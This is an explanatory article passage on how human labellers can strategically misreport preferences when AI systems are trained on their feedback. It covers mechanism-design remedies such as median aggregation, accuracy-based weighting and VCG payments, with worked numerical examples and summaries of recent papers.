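Cen and colleagues also point out that such behaviour could make a company's own tests hard to interpret. If a new recommendation program gets more likes than the old one, users may prefer its suggestions, or they may be working harder to steer it towards better ones.

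### Promises instead of corrections

A designer can choose a rule for using the labels that makes truthful labeling the teacher's best strategy, instead of guessing how the teacher will distort them. Economists call this *mechanism design*.

In the example with a bias of 0.1, suppose the learner promises to add 0.1 to the teacher's report and to cap its answer at 0.9. A teacher with a target of 0.5 reports 0.5 and gets the 0.6 it wants. A teacher with a target of 0.85 wants 0.95, but it can't get an answer above 0.9, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The learner's average squared error falls to 0.009, less than a third of the error with two messages. Even at a bias of 0.25, where messages alone convey nothing, the same kind of rule with a cap of 0.75 halves the learner's error.

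The learner has to keep its promise. After a report of 0.5, it knows that the target is 0.5 and would do better to break the promise and answer 0.5. The teacher will exaggerate again if it expects the learner to do this. A fixed rule, such as a published formula for combining labels, can make the promise credible.

When several people give labels, the rule for combining them can use their answers to limit each other's influence. Suppose three labellers rate how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and their preferred values are 2, 4 and 9. If they rate truthfully and the system takes the average, the result is 5. The third labeller can raise this to 5.33 by reporting 10. The others can respond, and the ratings settle at 1, 1 and 10, none of which matches what the labeller prefers. The labeller who wants a 4 reports 1 because that brings the average to 4.

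If the system takes the median, the result is 4, and the third labeller gains nothing by reporting 10, because 4 is still the middle rating. They can change the result only by reporting a number below 4, which would move it further from 9. Likewise, the first labeller can only raise the result, which would move it further from their own rating. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof if everybody has one favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. This finding goes back to Moulin (1980).

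The median does not depend on how far the third labeller's preference is from the others'. If each person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the result and their favourite value, the total is 29 at the median and 26 at the average of truthful ratings. The designer accepts a slightly worse result in exchange for ratings that show what people want.

### One strategic labeller

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI systems trained on comparisons of replies. Each labeller has a reward function that gives a weight to each feature of a reply. Truthful labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with these weights, while a strategic labeller answers as though their weights were different. Labellers want the trained system to behave as they like, but the designer wants it to maximise the average reward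 across all labellers.

In one of the paper's examples, two labellers each care about only one feature of a reply. The first cares about what we can call detail, and the second about friendliness. Reply A scores ½ on both features, and reply B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on friendliness. A is therefore worth 1 to the labellers in total and B is worth ¾, so the system should choose A. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, A's total appears to be only ½ while B's is still ¾, and the system chooses B. The first labeller's reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

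Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such lies can make two recent training methods fail, one that maximises a cautious estimate of total reward and one that prioritises the worst-off labeller. They prove that a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all of the value under the cautious method.

The lie in the proof concerns a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten labellers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the method accepts weights of up to 10. One reply scores 0.99 on accuracy, so its total value is 9.9. Another scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on humour and 1 on emoji. An eleventh labeller gives humour a weight of 1 and cares about nothing else, but claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 10. The system then calculates a value of 10 for the second reply and chooses it, although its true value is 0.01.

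This lie works only because the ten honest labellers' preferences are weak compared with the largest weight the method accepts. If each of the ten had given accuracy a weight of 2, the lie would have failed. The proposition is therefore a warning about methods that let one person claim a very strong preference, not an estimate of the damage a typical labeller could do.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also traces manipulation to how strong labellers' preferences appear. A labeller who chooses reply A 60% of the time appears to prefer it slightly, while one who chooses it every time appears to prefer it strongly, so a labeller can exaggerate a slight preference by choosing the same reply more consistently. If every labeller always picks the reply they prefer, they can lie only about which one that is. In this limit, training on human comparisons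 converges to a strategyproof rule that settles each issue separately.

The paper also bounds how far the trained system can depart from this limit when truthful labels are noisy. Each labeller's share of the bound shrinks with the factor e^(−ηm), where η measures how consistent the choices are and m is how strong the labeller's weakest preference is among the questions that matter in use. If the labeller picks the preferred reply 73% of the time on that question, the factor is 0.37, and at 99.3% it is 0.007. People comparing good replies often have only a slight preference, so the limit may describe much real data poorly.

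A labeller can also change the result by lying about the order of their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that when the learner cannot see relevant differences between labellers, training on comparisons implicitly follows the *Borda count*, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three labellers each rank four replies, giving 3 points to the first, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Two prefer them in the order B, A, C, D, and the third prefers A, B, C, D. If all three are honest, B wins by 8 points to A's 7. If the third labeller falsely ranks B last, A wins by 7 points to 6.

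### The cost of making truth the best answer

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best policy's average reward, no matter how many labels it uses.

The proof treats training as an election in which the replies are candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, implies that when at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is to let one fixed voter decide. Suppose this voter values reply A at 1 and reply B at just under 1, while nine others value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The rule picks A, worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost 10. A strategyproof rule can instead choose between just two fixed candidates, but both may be worthless to everyone. Choosing at random between such rules does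 not remove the problem.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a designer can do better by assuming more about the task. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, requires that the system can adjust every feature independently of the others. It works as follows:

1. It estimates each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed labels most probable.)
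2. It takes the median across labellers separately for each feature, which gives a set of possible medians because the weights are uncertain.
3. It rates every policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest rating.

Suppose three labellers give humour weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median, 0.3, is positive, so the system uses as much humour as it can. The third labeller gains nothing by claiming a weight of 5, because the median would still be 0.3. The first labeller wants less humour, but can only raise the median by misreporting.

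The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that features are independent. In the example of detail and friendliness, the first labeller lied about friendliness because the system could not become more detailed without becoming less friendly. If the system could raise both separately, each labeller would get what they wanted without lying. The guarantee therefore does not cover the kind of trade-off that gave labellers a reason to lie, and real replies involve many trade-offs, such as between brevity and detail.

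With noisy labels the method is only approximately strategyproof. A labeller with a weak preference may gain by overstating it, to prevent estimation errors from reversing its sign. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most

constant · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and δ is the probability that the limit does not hold. κ is large if the labeller's comparisons give little information about some of the policies that the system could adopt. Methods that assume honest labels usually need good data only about the best policy, but this method needs it about every policy, because a lie could lead the system to any of them. Apart from the small effect of δ, halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons.

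Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. One part of their upper limit on the remaining loss shrinks as labellers are added, but another grows in proportion to the number of labellers, so twice as many labellers may need four times as many comparisons each. The argument also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not always. If 60% of labellers give humour a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 and the average is 0.34, so the system avoids humour although using it would raise the average reward. The paper supports its method with proofs and does not test it on people.

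### Weighting labellers by their record

If the system later learns the correct answers, it can reward accuracy directly. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a company that collects labels every week. Each labeller reports the probability that one reply is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of the reports. It then observes from customers' experience which reply was in fact better, and updates each labeller's weight:

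new weight = old weight · (1 − α · average squared error)

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and α sets how quickly weights change. Labellers want as much total weight as possible over the whole period.

Labellers do best by reporting their true beliefs because the error is squared. A labeller who thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the first reply is better expects an error of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they report 1. For five labellers and 100 weeks, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. With these average errors, an honest labeller ends up with about three times the weight of an equally well-informed labeller who always exaggerates.

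The system's *regret* is its total squared error minus that of the best labeller. Hao and Duan prove that with their rule, regret grows at most in proportion to √T over T weeks, so average weekly regret approaches zero. With equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to T. In their early simulations, the most accurate of five labellers gained the most weight, and average regret fell over time with their rule but not with the mean or the median. The simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so they illustrate the proofs but are not evidence about human labellers.

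Hao and Duan find that the median does not produce honest labels in their setting, because their labellers want the system to use their own report, whatever its value. In the formality example, a labeller who wants a 9 gains by reporting 4 if the system then picks that labeller's rating. The labellers all converge on the same number, which may not be anyone's true opinion. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about the median because their labellers have different goals.

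| | Median of estimated weights (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Weights that follow accuracy (Hao and Duan) |
|---|---|---|
| What labellers want | A trained system that behaves as they prefer | As much weight as possible in later weeks |
| What labellers know | Their own reward function; truth is nearly the best answer whatever others report | Their own belief about which reply is better, but not the other labellers' beliefs |
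| What the system learns | Only the comparisons | The comparisons and, later, the correct answers |
| When truth may stop being the best answer | The system has to trade one feature against another | Labellers care more about this week's result than about later weight |

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that people usually care about what the trained system does rather than their weight in an estimate. The difference would matter most near the end of a project. A labeller whose honest report would be 0.7, but who wants the system to strongly favour the first reply, loses nothing by reporting 1 in the last week, because no later estimate will use their weight.

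The accuracy rule also requires correct answers, which no sensor can provide for a question such as how formal a chatbot should be. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extend the rule to questions that do have correct answers, such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m., which road sensors can determine after a delay. They prove that a related rule keeps workers honest even if only one answers in each period, again with regret that grows in proportion to √T.

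### Paying for honest labels

Payments can also give people a reason to report truthfully. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a classic scheme from economics, to preference labels. Each participant pays for the loss their report causes the others. According to the paper, most earlier work on learning from preferences assumed truthful reports.

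In the example of detail and friendliness, the first labeller's lie lowers the second labeller's payoff by ½. If the first labeller has to pay this amount, lying leaves them with ¾ − ½ = ¼, while telling the truth leaves them with ½ and nothing to pay. Honest labellers may also have to pay. Without the second labeller, the system would choose reply B, so the second labeller's honest label lowers the first labeller's payoff by ¼, and the second labeller owes that amount. Few people would do labelling work unless their wages covered such charges. The scheme also requires labellers to value the system's behaviour in money.

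Some schemes pay people for honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions output agreement, in which people earn money when their answers match, and the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A labeller who cares strongly about the system's politics may still give up a small payment to influence the system, and a group could earn the payment for matching answers by agreeing on one in advance.

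There is little evidence on how people respond to such payments in AI training. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) simulated three labellers who chose among three labels, 1,000 times over, and confirmed that its scheme paid more for truthful reports than for any other fixed strategy. But it programmed every labeller to tell the truth and matched the setting exactly to the theory, so it does not show whether people would notice the incentive or act on it.

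### When to use a model and when to use a rule

Modelling the teacher is better when teacher and learner want the same result. A rule that rewards only true answers would discourage the false but helpful labels that people use to steer a search, as in the 2020 curve-searching task of Colella and colleagues. Modelling also suits biases that do not change when the designer corrects for them. If raters prefer long replies without realising it, the designer can subtract the effect of length, and the raters will not compensate by favouring even longer replies.

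A rule is safer when labellers gain from misleading the system and can find out how it uses their answers, but the designer must be able to keep to it. The median also needs several labellers with independent views, because a group of more than half the labellers can choose the result. The accuracy rule needs outcomes that somebody can check.

A learner with a single teacher has fewer options. If it has no other information and cannot commit to a rule, it can get only rough messages from a biased teacher, and nothing once the bias is large enough. It may do better to look for evidence the teacher does not control.

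Music services fall between these cases. A listener may click "like" on a song they hate because they enjoy its genre and have no button for saying so. Separate controls for the song, the artist and the genre would give such listeners less reason to send a false signal, but would not help with someone who wants to hide their taste.

A teacher-aware learner needs to know how the teacher plans. A strategyproof rule works for any plan, but only for certain goals, so its designer must still make assumptions about what the teacher wants. For example, taking the median gives labellers a reason to be honest if they want the result to be close to their own view, but a reason to copy others if they want the system to pick their answer.
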